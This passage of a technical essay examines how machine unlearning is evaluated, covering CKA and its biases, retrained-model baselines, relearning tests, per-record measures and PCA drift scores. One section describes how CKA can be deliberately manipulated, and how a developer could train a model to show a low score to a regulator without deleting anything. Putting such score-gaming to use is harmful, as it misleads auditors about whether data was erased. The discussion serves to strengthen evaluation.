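Suppose instead that the unlearned model keeps the birthplace and starts using the third feature for something unrelated, such as whether the question is long or short. Then Z = [10a, b, 30c], with c = (1, −1, −1, 1). This gives ‖ZᵀX‖² = 400² + 4² = 160,016 and ‖ZᵀZ‖ = √(400² + 4² + 3600²), or about 3,622. CKA falls to 160,016 / (400.02 · 3,622) = 0.11. But the second feature is unchanged, so anyone can read the birthplace from it as before.

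| New activations | Can the birthplace be read? | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| [10a, 0, 0] | No | 0.99995 |
| [10a, b, 30c] | Yes, perfectly | 0.11 |
| [10a, 100b, 0] | Yes, perfectly | 0.02 |

So a CKA score, high or low, doesn't show whether a network has kept a fact. In this example the score even ranks the three cases the wrong way round.

The reason is that CKA weights each direction of the activations by how much they vary along it, once for each network. Kornblith and colleagues make this explicit by rewriting the score as

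CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²),

where uᵢ and vⱼ are the directions of variation of the two sets of activations across the inputs, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the amounts of variation. The birthplace has one hundredth of the language's variance (4 against 400), so it has one ten-thousandth of its weight in the score.

Rescaling every feature to the same variance first would lower the score for the deleted birthplace from 0.99995 to 0.71, but the drop is this large only because the layer had two active features. With 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance, deleting one gives a score of √(999/1000), or 0.9995. Whatever the weighting, a score for a whole layer will hardly change when one fact among thousands is lost.

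The same thing happens in real networks. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which Ding, Denain and Steinhardt removed the low-variance directions from a network's activations. Probes trained on what was left were clearly less accurate, but CKA barely changed.

### CKA as an average over many readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out exactly what CKA does imply about the information that a linear readout can extract. Let z be a target, one number per input, such as +1 for Valparaíso and −1 for Lisbon. A linear readout predicts it as Xw, a weighted sum of the features. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w to maximise

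(1/n) zᵀXw − (λ/2)‖w‖²,

which rewards agreement with the target and penalises large weights. The best weights are w = Xᵀz/(nλ), so the prediction is Kz/(nλ), where K is the Gram matrix again. The second network's prediction is Lz/(nλ). Leaving out the constants, the dot product of the two predictions is zᵀKLz. Averaged over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this becomes tr(KL), and dividing by the same average for each network with itself gives linear CKA.

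CKA is therefore the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of two networks over random tasks. Two parts of that description explain the four-question example, and the first is "average". For the birthplace target z = b, the original activations give the prediction 4b and those without the birthplace give zero, so the predictions don't agree at all. For the language target z = a, both give 400a. The average agreement is close to perfect because the language prediction is much larger.

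That difference in size comes from the second part, the penalty on large weights. Without it, a readout could multiply the small birthplace feature by 100. If the penalty applies to the size of the prediction instead of the weights, the same derivation leads to a CCA score, which does not depend on scale.

Harvey and colleagues also consider the best and worst cases over all targets of fixed length. These are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2, so they are easy to compute, although most of the field reports only the average. Harvey and colleagues suggest also scoring particular targets when a researcher has a specific hypothesis. Someone testing unlearning always has one, because they know which fact should be gone, and a score for that target is much more relevant than an average over random ones.

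The same paper also compares CKA with the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the average readouts are close, but close readouts don't guarantee a small Procrustes distance when the Gram matrices differ in many directions at once. In that sense, the Procrustes distance is the stricter measure. For the deleted birthplace, with each set of activations scaled to a total length of 1, it is 0.10 on a scale that runs up to 1.41. The corresponding distance between the two Gram matrices, scaled in the same way, is only 0.01. The Procrustes distance therefore shows the deletion more clearly, but few people would read 0.10 out of 1.41 as a sign that a fact was gone.

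Geometry can also be left out altogether. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X as similar if

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

which means that someone who knows one of them learns nothing more about the input from the other. This definition sorts the three cases in the table correctly. The stretched activations and those with the added feature count as similar to the original ones, because each set identifies all four questions, and the set without the birthplace does not. But the definition is hard to use on a real network. As long as every input gets slightly different activations, the layer still identifies the input, and so in principle it holds everything about it, however hard that would be to extract. Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a similarity score for a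 related reason: in a network whose layers are all invertible, it is the same between any two layers.

### Which layers change in catastrophic forgetting

The best-known study to use CKA to measure forgetting is by Ramasesh and colleagues, who trained networks on one half of CIFAR-10 and then on the other. For each layer, they computed CKA between its activations before and after the second task. CKA was high in the lower layers, near the input, but the upper layers had changed a great deal. The pattern held in three types of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and in a second setting, where the categories stay the same but their members change. For example, "medium mammals" are first foxes and porcupines, then possums and raccoons.

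A network's activations could change during the second task without its accuracy on the first task falling, so the CKA scores alone don't show that the upper layers cause the forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues got stronger evidence from interventions. Resetting the upper layers recovered much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the same number of lower layers recovered much less. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it, so those layers didn't need to change. In a third test, they kept the lower layers as the second task had left them, reset the upper layers and retrained only those on the first task. Retraining just the last couple of stages nearly restored the original accuracy.

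They also trained a new linear classifier on the network's internal activations after the second task, to see how well these still separated the classes of the first:

| First-task accuracy | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 77.1% | 79.7% | 86.9% |
| After the second task | 59.2% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| New linear classifier on the activations after the second task | 75.9% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
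| The same kind of classifier on an untrained network | 42.0% | 54.3% | 44.7% |

For ResNet and VGG, the new classifier came within about a percentage point of the original accuracy, so most of what looked lost in the output was still available in the network's internal activations. The new classifier relied more on the earlier layers than one trained before the forgetting did, which fits the CKA result.

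However, some of this may not be left over from the first task. Features learned from dogs and frogs can help a network recognise cats and deer, so a network trained only on the second task would be a better control than an untrained one. Some of the networks with retrained upper layers did better on the first task than they had originally, which suggests that the second task had improved some features.

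Two common remedies for forgetting are elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task, and replay buffers, which mix some old examples into the new training. When Ramasesh and colleagues strengthened either remedy, accuracy on the first task fell less and CKA rose, mainly in the upper layers.

But a layer can change without the network forgetting a task. In a simplified model, Ramasesh and colleagues freeze the features after the first task and let only the last layer learn. The change in the network's output for an old input x then depends on the dot products between its features and those of the new training inputs. These are entries of a Gram matrix between old and new inputs. If they are all zero, the output for x stays the same however much the last layer's weights change. Ramasesh and colleagues confirmed this by rotating the features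 of the second task away from those of the first. The model also helps explain why forgetting was worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, since very different tasks don't interfere with each other and nearly identical ones require the same outputs.

Later work on CKA gives reasons to rely more on the interventions than on the scores. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that early layers are similar even in networks trained on different datasets, so a high score there is expected whether or not the network has kept anything specific to the old task. Davari and colleagues compared three networks: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels for the same images, and one not trained at all. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, although the filters in those layers, the small patterns that they respond to, looked drastically different and were not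 equally useful. The images and the network's design can therefore produce a high score in the lower layers without any shared learning.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, found something similar in networks that process sequences. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three simple tasks, such as remembering the last signal on each of three channels. All the networks did well and, at a more abstract level, solved each task in much the same way, but similarity scores like CKA and CCA grouped them by architecture. A trained and an untrained network with the same architecture could look more alike than two trained networks with different architectures. Studies of forgetting usually compare networks with the same architecture, which avoids the worst of this problem, but it also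 makes the baseline score fairly high.

### Outliers and deliberate manipulation

The unrelated feature 30c in the example was artificial, and so large that one might doubt whether anything like it occurs. Davari and colleagues show that much less is needed. They take a set of activations, leave a subset S where it is, and move all the other points by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, CKA between the old and the new set tends to

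ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D,

where ρ is the share of points in S (at most half) and D is the effective number of dimensions along which the activations vary. The moved points keep their positions relative to one another, and so do the points in S.

The formula also applies when only one point moves. With 10,000 inputs and D = 25, moving one point of average length far away while the others stay in place reduces CKA to about 0.0005, because the new Gram matrix contains little except the contrast between that point and the rest.

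Davari and colleagues tried this on real activations from the last layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 network. A linear classifier could sort these activations into the ten classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved one class away from the others, in a direction that didn't cross any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA quickly fell towards zero, while the same classifier still sorted both the old and the new activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single point could also lower the score, but the point had to move a long way. In a similar test on artificial data, CKA with the RBF kernel also fell, unless σ was very small (0.2 of the median distance between points). A kernel that narrow depends only on close neighbours and did worse in the layer-matching test, at 80.6%.

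An unlearning method that shifts the forget-set activations to one side would have much the same effect as this experiment. The CKA score would be low, which might look like thorough erasure, even though every distinction within the forget set survived.

Davari and colleagues also changed the score on purpose, by retraining a network to keep its outputs while matching a chosen table of CKA values between its own layers. The original network was 85.9% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% after they pushed the similarity between all its layers as high as possible, and 85.4% after they pushed it as low as possible. They could even make the table resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with almost no loss of accuracy. In one of the retrained networks, they found that training had shifted part of one class away from the rest, as in the theorem, although they had not explicitly trained it to do so.

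These tables compare layers within one network, but the theorem also applies to comparisons between an original model and an unlearned one. If a regulator accepted a low CKA score as proof of deletion, a developer could train the model to produce that score without deleting anything. Davari and colleagues don't recommend abandoning CKA, and note that many applications may never encounter the changes that cause problems for it. They advise using several measures together, particularly when nobody can check how the model was made. Plotting the activations is another easy precaution, since a shifted class or a single outlier is often visible.

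### Few inputs and many features

CKA also has a statistical bias, which is worst when the probe set is small and the layer is wide. Every input is perfectly similar to itself, so both Gram matrices have large positive numbers on the diagonal. With many features, the activations of unrelated inputs are nearly at right angles, and the other entries are small by comparison. Two networks with nothing in common then have Gram matrices that look alike. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for two unrelated random matrices with N inputs and P₁ and P₂ features, which simplifies to

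CKA ≈ √(P₁/(P₁ + N + 1)) · √(P₂/(P₂ + N + 1)).

With 4,096 features in each network, a reasonable width for a language model, the formula gives 0.98 for pure noise on 100 forget-set questions and 0.29 on 10,000. The bias will usually be milder for real activations, because they vary along far fewer directions than they have features, but forget sets are often small, which makes the bias worse.

The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. If K̃ and L̃ are the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, an unbiased estimate of HSIC for fixed features is

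1/(n(n − 3)) · [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) · 1ᵀK̃L̃1],

where 1 is a column of ones. Putting this into the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated activations. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with others of up to 250,000 features. Ordinary CKA rose steadily as features were added, and the debiased version stayed at zero.

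Murphy and colleagues then compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images hardly lowered ordinary CKA. The debiased score was zero for the shuffled data, slightly positive for correctly matched brain scans, and zero for magnetic recordings even when correctly matched. They recommend reporting a shuffled and a random control next to every score. This would be just as useful in unlearning and takes almost no extra work. If CKA between the original and the unlearned model stays high after the questions are shuffled, it is weak evidence about those questions. However, debiased CKA can still miss changes in small directions. It is 0.99996 for the four questions with the birthplace deleted.

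The number of inputs needed for a stable CKA value depends on the kernel. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that, for image networks, most versions of CKA became stable with about ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while the narrow RBF kernel needed more. Few forget sets contain even the 10,000 images that most versions needed.

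Even debiased CKA is not free of bias. It divides one unbiased estimate by the square root of two others, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no correction can remove the problem completely, because CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. The squared centred kernel distance, which uses the same ingredients without the division, does have one:

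CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 · HSIC(K, L).

Here each Gram matrix is first divided by its number of features. Xiong and colleagues treat both the inputs and the features as random samples from larger populations, as in brain recordings, where an experiment reaches only some of the neurons. Their estimator therefore leaves out every product that pairs an input with itself and, within one network, every product that pairs a feature with itself. With ε = 1/n + 1/P₁ + 1/P₂, its variance is at most a constant times CKD² · ε + ε². The estimate is most precise when the two networks are similar, and more complex inputs don't make it less precise. Because the error depends on both sample sizes, they advise keeping the numbers of inputs and features about equal. In an artificial network one can record every feature of a layer, so the number of inputs is usually what limits precision.

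Xiong and colleagues don't present the distance as a better measure overall. The distance depends on the scale of the activations, so doubling all of them changes it, which CKA's normalisation was meant to prevent. Like CKA, it also gives most weight to the large directions. In the four-question example, ignoring constant factors, deleting the birthplace moves the activations by a distance of 4, and adding the unrelated feature moves them by 3,600.

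## Which model to compare with: the original or one retrained without the data

How to interpret an unlearned model's similarity score depends on which network the model is compared with. Low CKA with the original model shows that the features have changed, but damage to the network can also change them. High CKA with a retrained model is better evidence of forgetting, because it shows that the features resemble those of a network that never saw the forget set.

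Interpreting a comparison with a retrained model requires two more scores. The first is the original model's score against the retrained model, which gives the starting point for unlearning. The second is the score between two retrained models, since no two training runs produce quite the same network. An unlearned model cannot be expected to come closer to a retrained model than another retrained model does.

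### Forgetting 100 of 1,000 classes

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, compared unlearned models with both references. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and used nine methods to remove 100 classes chosen at random. They computed CKA on three other image collections and then averaged it. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA with the retrained model |
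|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 86.9 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 86.3 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 61.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 9.4 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the network to assign each forget-set image to the retained class with the highest probability under the original model. DUCK moves the image's features towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. Both methods came within a few points of the retrained model's accuracy, but pseudo-labelling raised CKA with that model by only 2.3 points. All nine methods produced networks more similar to the original than to the retrained model.

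Kim and colleagues then reran the methods, updating only the last layer. Accuracy changed relatively little, and the fully updated networks had features much like the frozen ones. They concluded that the methods mostly modify the last layer, since that is the easiest way to satisfy an objective based on outputs.

However, greater similarity to the original model does not prove that unlearning failed. Unlearning starts from the original's weights, so some resemblance is expected. The study also used only one retrained model, which scores 100% against itself, so the results don't show how similar a second retrained model would have been to the first.

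The original and retrained models were also already about 88% similar on ImageNet, which leaves little room for a similarity score to show whether unlearning has worked. Kim and colleagues suggest that the network learns much the same features from the other 900 classes. If the 100 randomly chosen classes include a few birds, for example, plenty of other birds remain.

They therefore chose classes to forget that resemble the comparison images. For CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, they averaged the features of each class and removed the ImageNet classes closest to the birds. Removing 100 random classes gave a CKA of 82.1% between the original and retrained models on the CUB photographs. Removing the 100 most bird-like classes gave 69.7%, and removing the 300 most bird-like gave 59.6%.

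This design also gave stronger evidence of residual information. Kim and colleagues classified each test photograph by a vote among the five labelled photographs with the most similar features. This method classified 14.0% of the birds correctly using features from the model retrained without 300 bird-like classes, 35.8% using features from the model that had unlearned those classes by pseudo-labelling, and 43.4% using the original model's features. Yet the pseudo-labelled model's accuracy on ImageNet was within about two points of the retrained model's on every measure. Unlike CKA, which only shows that two sets of features differ, this test shows which set is more useful for recognising birds.

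The accuracy and CKA results were similar for two newer image networks, Swin-T and ConvNeXt. But both started from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset that covers most of the same classes. Their "retrained" models had therefore probably been trained on the forgotten classes before, which makes them a weaker reference.

### Ten retrained models instead of one

Yong and colleagues accounted for random variation by retraining the model ten times with different random seeds. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the aeroplane class as the forget set. They kept an eleventh retrained model out of the reference group as a control. They compared activations in the last layer before the head, because in earlier layers even the original model scored about 0.9 against a retrained one.

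| Model | Forget accuracy | Forget-set CKA with retrained models | Retain-set CKA with retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Held-out retrained | 0.00% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 0.891 |
| POUR-P | 0.00% | 0.627 | 0.915 |
| SSD | 0.00% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55% | 0.443 | 0.750 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
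| UNSIR | 0.00% | 0.017 | 0.044 |

The CKA values are averages over the ten reference models. The control's 0.800 on the forget set is a more realistic target than 1. The two POUR methods, which work directly on the features, came closest to that target but closed only about a fifth of the gap between it and the original model's 0.580.

Yong and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling, to decide whether such a gap exceeds chance. They redrew the set of ten reference models 10,000 times with replacement. For each draw, they set an interval from the scores between pairs of retrained models and checked whether the model under test fell outside it. They called the result "detected" if the model fell outside in at least 95% of draws, "no signature" if it did so in 5% or less, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For forget-set CKA, the reference interval ran from about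 0.777 to 0.836.

Under this rule, a score outside the interval is evidence that the model differs from retrained ones, but a score inside it is deliberately not taken as proof of forgetting. For example, the original model has forgotten nothing, but its average retain-set CKA of 0.916 is within the retrained models' interval of 0.914 to 0.936.

Yong and colleagues applied the rule to six measures. One is the cosine of the angle between the average change in features from the original model to the unlearned one and the average change produced by retraining. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. SCRUB scored 0.925 on the forget set but −0.280 on the retain set, compared with 0.956 and 0.543 for the held-out retrained model. SCRUB therefore moved the features of the aeroplanes in roughly the same direction as retraining did, but moved those of the other classes in a partly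 opposite direction.

Two more measures apply CKA separately to the part of the features along the retraining direction and to the rest. For the two POUR methods, the mismatch was concentrated along that direction, more than it was for random directions or for the differences between retrained models. For Amnesiac and UNSIR, the mismatch was severe in both parts.

The rule detected a mismatch for all seven unlearning methods on all six measures, except that POUR-P was inconclusive on the two retain-set measures. The held-out retrained model passed five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, where it fell outside the interval in 18% of the draws. This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one control. Starting all these networks from weights pretrained on another image collection, CIFAR-100, probably made the retrained models more alike and the interval narrower. Tests on larger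 datasets and other architectures showed a similar pattern, but each used only one retrained model, so they had no interval.

### The same outputs from different features

The theorem of Yong and colleagues, that equal outputs do not guarantee equal features, has a short proof. Let the head be linear, so that the output is f(x) = Wh(x), and choose a nonzero vector z₀ with Wz₀ = 0. Such vectors exist whenever the layer has more features than the network has outputs. ResNet-18 has 512 features and, for CIFAR-10, ten outputs, so there are at least 502 independent directions to choose from. Now start with a retrained model's features hᵣ and define

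hᵤ(x) = hᵣ(x) + z₀ for x in the forget set, and hᵤ(x) = hᵣ(x) for x in the retain set.

For a forget-set input, the output is Whᵤ(x) = Whᵣ(x) + Wz₀ = Whᵣ(x), the same as before. But the features have shifted by z₀, and a weighted sum of them can reveal the shift.

CKA would miss this difference if computed on the forget set or the retain set alone, because centring removes a shift that all forget-set inputs share, and the retain-set features have not changed.

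The theorem, which Yong and colleagues call modest, shows that such a network exists, but not that training ever produces one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment that comes close to producing one. A model trained on all the data was trained further until its outputs nearly matched those of a model that had never seen the forget set. When both models were then trained on the forget set, the matched one learned it significantly faster. Matching outputs had evidently not removed everything left by its original training.

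### When a mismatch is not residual information

The vector in the theorem need not encode any information worth hiding. If, instead of z₀, we add a positive multiple of it for authors born in Valparaíso and a negative multiple for those born in Lisbon, the features reveal every birthplace. If we add random multiples, the features reveal nothing. In both cases, the outputs match those of a retrained model but the features differ.

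The CKA scores of Yong and colleagues show that distance from the retrained models doesn't reliably measure leftover information. The original model, which has fully learned the aeroplane class, scores 0.580, while SCRUB, Boundary Shrink, Amnesiac and UNSIR all score lower. If a lower score meant more leftover information, these four would hold more about aeroplanes than the network they started from, which makes no sense. UNSIR's 0.017 most likely reflects its damage to the whole network. SCRUB had no such damage, but a linear probe could read little more about the class from its features than from a retrained model's. Scrambling a retrained model's features would also produce a mismatch, even though that model was never trained on aeroplanes.

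A relearning test addresses the question more directly. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned models on five forget-set images and counted how many epochs (passes through those images) it took for accuracy on new aeroplane images to reach 90%.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
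| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than any retrained model and stayed much more accurate on the other classes. This is good evidence of residual information, although it rests on only three runs per method. SCRUB's result looks more dramatic but provides almost no evidence, because a network that calls every image an aeroplane would also reach 90% on aeroplanes and 0% on everything else.

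CKA did not predict these results. Amnesiac had by far the largest mismatch of the four methods and never recovered, while POUR-D had the smallest and recovered quickly. A mismatch shows that an unlearned model is not equivalent to a retrained one. Showing that it still retains information about the forget set requires a test in which it does better than the retrained model, as in the bird classification or in relearning.

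If the retain set contains near-copies of a deleted example, a model retrained without that example will still make almost the same prediction for it as the original model. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies this effect, which it calls retained support, in models that predict properties of materials. It treats removing broader knowledge and matching a retrained model as separate goals.

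In such cases a score may fail to detect even a perfect deletion. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested evaluation methods on models retrained without the data, and on one of its measures found little separation between these and the original. It is therefore worth scoring the original and a retrained model first. If the two scores are about the same, the measure is not useful for judging a model in between.

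### Comparing one record at a time

CKA gives one score for a whole set of inputs, but a deletion request often concerns one person's records. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) propose measures that apply to each record separately. They compare activations from the last layer before the head using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction.

Let s(x) be the similarity between record x's activations in the unlearned model and in the retrained model. Their main measure is

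M₂ = mean of s(x) over the forget set − median of s(x) over the retain set.

The target (null) value is zero, which means the two models agree as well on forgotten records as on retained ones. Cosma and Finke interpret a negative value as residual memorisation.

Unlike CKA, cosine similarity between two models changes if one model's features rotate. Cosma and Finke therefore started the original and the retrained model from the same random weights. The average similarity was 0.993 for these pairs, compared with 0.431 for retrained models with different starting weights.

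They tested four unlearning methods on ten tabular datasets, such as medical and financial records, using a small network with two hidden layers. They used each method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the records, which made twelve conditions, and ran each condition with ten random seeds per dataset. On average, membership inference was close to guessing for every method. M₂ was negative in all twelve conditions, and significantly so in ten according to a statistical model that allows for differences between datasets.

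But the effects are very small, from −0.0008 to −0.0047 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Cosma and Finke say they have not shown any exploitable risk when only a classifier's outputs are visible.

The definition may also produce some of the effect by itself, because it subtracts a median from a mean. Suppose that in both the forget set and the retain set, nine out of ten records have a similarity of 0.999 and the tenth has 0.979. The mean is 0.997 and the median is 0.999, so M₂ is −0.002, which is about the size of the reported gaps, even though the two sets do not differ. The retain sets in the study did have a tail of low values like this. When Cosma and Finke replace the retain set's median with its mean, the number of significant conditions falls from twelve to three on a test that pools all the runs, and five of the gaps change sign.

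They defend the median as less sensitive to that tail, and want the mean to count every forgotten record, including outliers. They also checked that M₂ is centred near zero for pairs of retrained models. But those pairs had different starting weights and therefore much lower similarities, so the check doesn't show whether the tail matters for models that start from the same weights. The three conditions that remain significant suggest a real difference in some cases, but the result is much weaker than "ten of twelve" implies.

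Two other findings are evidence against interpreting M₂ as leftover memory. Unlearning generally made the forgotten records less similar to the retrained model than they had been in the original, so it created at least part of the mismatch. And when Cosma and Finke trained on small random batches, as is usual, instead of on all the data at once, M₂ became positive for three of the four methods.

Their other measure, M₄, needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record x, let s_f(x) be its similarity to the nearest retained record within the unlearned model. For each retained record x′, let s_r(x′) be its similarity to the nearest other retained record. Then

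M₄(x) = share of retained records x′ for which s_r(x′) ≤ s_f(x),

and M₄ is the average over the forget set. The null value is 0.50, at which a forgotten record sits as close to its neighbours as a typical retained record does. Cosma and Finke take higher values as a sign of memorisation, and lower ones as a sign that unlearning has pushed the record too far away.

On the ten datasets, M₄ averaged between 0.506 and 0.538, and no condition was significant in the main analysis. Most of the variation was between datasets, and retrained models gave similar values to unlearned ones, so 0.50 is not a reliable target for any particular dataset.

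The highest values came from a network that Cosma and Finke trained to classify faces by gender. Their forget set contained all the photographs of certain people, and M₄ before unlearning was 0.94 when that set made up 1% of the data. They attribute this to the network memorising identity. But a retained photograph can have another picture of the same person as its nearest neighbour, while a forgotten one can't, because all of that person's pictures are in the forget set. If the features encoded identity strongly, this should push M₄ below 0.50. A retrained model's score on the same faces would help explain the result.

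### When there is no retrained model

For small networks, the compute needed for retraining is a poor reason to leave out the retrained model. Yong and colleagues trained all ten of their retrained models in less than one GPU-hour. Kim and colleagues needed about 78 hours to retrain one ImageNet model, compared with half an hour for pseudo-labelling. Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually impractical.

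If the forget set was used only in fine-tuning, repeating that stage without it, starting from the model as it was before fine-tuning, takes less computation than retraining from scratch. Yong and colleagues suggest this for large models but note that it doesn't help with data from the original training. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available approximation to a retrained model and stating clearly what it is.

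Retraining should also keep the training stages in the same order. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in different orders, then made each model unlearn the same dataset. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the targeted responses by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last.

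Yu and colleagues explain this with a linear model. If Δ₀ is the difference in weights between two models with different training histories, then after t steps of gradient ascent it is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

η is the step size and X holds the k forget-set inputs. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set, so the two models' predictions grow apart exponentially. After enough steps, they can't both match the same retrained model. The proof does not cover methods that also train on the retain set. It does show that "the retrained model" is not a single fixed target when training happens in stages.

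When no retrained model is available, Kim and colleagues suggest using CKA with the original model as a rough measure of how much a network has unlearned, but their own results show that this can mislead. Gradient ascent would look like one of the best methods, because it ruined the features and so had very low similarity to the original. In another experiment, they added random noise during pseudo-labelling, and with enough noise, similarity to both the original and the retrained model fell sharply. Low CKA with the original can at most show that something changed, and only if the features still work well on other data.

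Instead of retraining, *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the original model's outputs on held-out inputs to approximate how a retrained model would treat the forget set. The method uses these outputs as a training target, but they could also serve as a reference for testing. This makes sense for individual examples, since the network should respond to a forgotten photograph of a dog as it would to any new photograph of a dog. It wouldn't work for a whole class, because the original model recognises new members of that class too. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) avoids a reference model by testing for the statistical dependence that training on a set of examples leaves in a model.

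*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) examines the limits of such substitutes. Yang and Yeung taught language models invented facts, so that they could also produce models retrained without those facts and check the substitutes against them. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, a fixed pass mark for retained knowledge was useless because even the model that had learned everything missed it in 41 cases. A test on held-out questions, anchored to the base model, did much better. It rejected the model that still knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained model in 44, but it caught one form of suppression in only 35. Yang and Yeung describe it as a necessary test, so passing it does not establish erasure. They also prove that a threshold for forgetting can be set without a retrained model only for some facts, and they place TOFU's invented biographies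 on the boundary.

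## Representational drift: how far the activations have moved

Representational drift is the change in a layer's activations on fixed inputs between two states of a model. Measuring it between an original model and its unlearned version doesn't require a retrained model. CKA captures only part of this drift because it ignores any shift that adds the same vector to every input's activations. Scores based on principal component analysis (PCA) can capture such a shift, but they miss other changes.

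### PCA similarity, shift and distance

PCA finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first principal component is the direction with the most variance, and the second has the most variance among the directions at right angles to the first. In the four-question example, these two components are the language feature and the birthplace feature.

Xu and colleagues compute three scores from these components. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between a layer's first principal component in the original model, c₁, and in the unlearned model, c₁′. Both have length 1, so the cosine is their dot product, c₁ · c₁′. A value of 1 means the main direction has not changed, and 0 means the new direction is at right angles to the old one. Because PCA software may return either c₁ or −c₁, which describe the same line, it is safer to use the absolute value than to interpret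 −1 as a reversal, as Xu and colleagues do.

PCA shift describes how far the activations have moved as a group. For one layer, the steps are:

1. Find the first two principal components of the original model's activations, c₁ and c₂.
2. Average the activations over all inputs, once for the original model (h̄) and once for the unlearned model (h̄′).
3. Compute how far the average has moved along each component: c₁ · (h̄′ − h̄) and c₂ · (h̄′ − h̄).

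The mean PCA distance combines these two numbers into a length and averages it over the network's L layers:

(1/L) · Σᵢ √([c₁ · (h̄′ − h̄)]² + [c₂ · (h̄′ − h̄)]²).

If a layer's average activation moves by 3 along the first component and by 4 along the second, that layer contributes 5.

The mean PCA distance depends only on the average activation. If half of the inputs move one way and the other half move equally far the opposite way, the distance is zero. If every input moves by the same vector, the distance can be huge, even though the differences between inputs are unchanged and the layer has lost no information about them. The weakness of PCA similarity is that it depends on a single direction out of thousands. In the four-question example, PCA similarity stays at 1 when the birthplace is deleted and falls to 0 under both changes that keep the birthplace readable. The mean PCA distance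 is 0 in all three cases because every feature still averages zero.

The distance is also measured in raw activation units, which differ between models. After gradient ascent on Qwen3-14B, Xu and colleagues measured a distance of 25.9, while forget accuracy was still 75.2%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distance was only 1.8 and forget accuracy was 0.1%.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, use a measure that avoids some of these problems. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

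100 · √( E‖P(h′(s) − h(s))‖² / E‖P h(s)‖² ),

where h(s) and h′(s) are the original and the new activations for text s, E is the average over texts, and P keeps only the part of the activations in a chosen set of directions. A value of 10 means that the typical displacement is a tenth of the activations' original size. The formula compares the models text by text before averaging, so opposite movements don't cancel out. But it still counts a rotation of all the activations as drift, although a rotation loses nothing.

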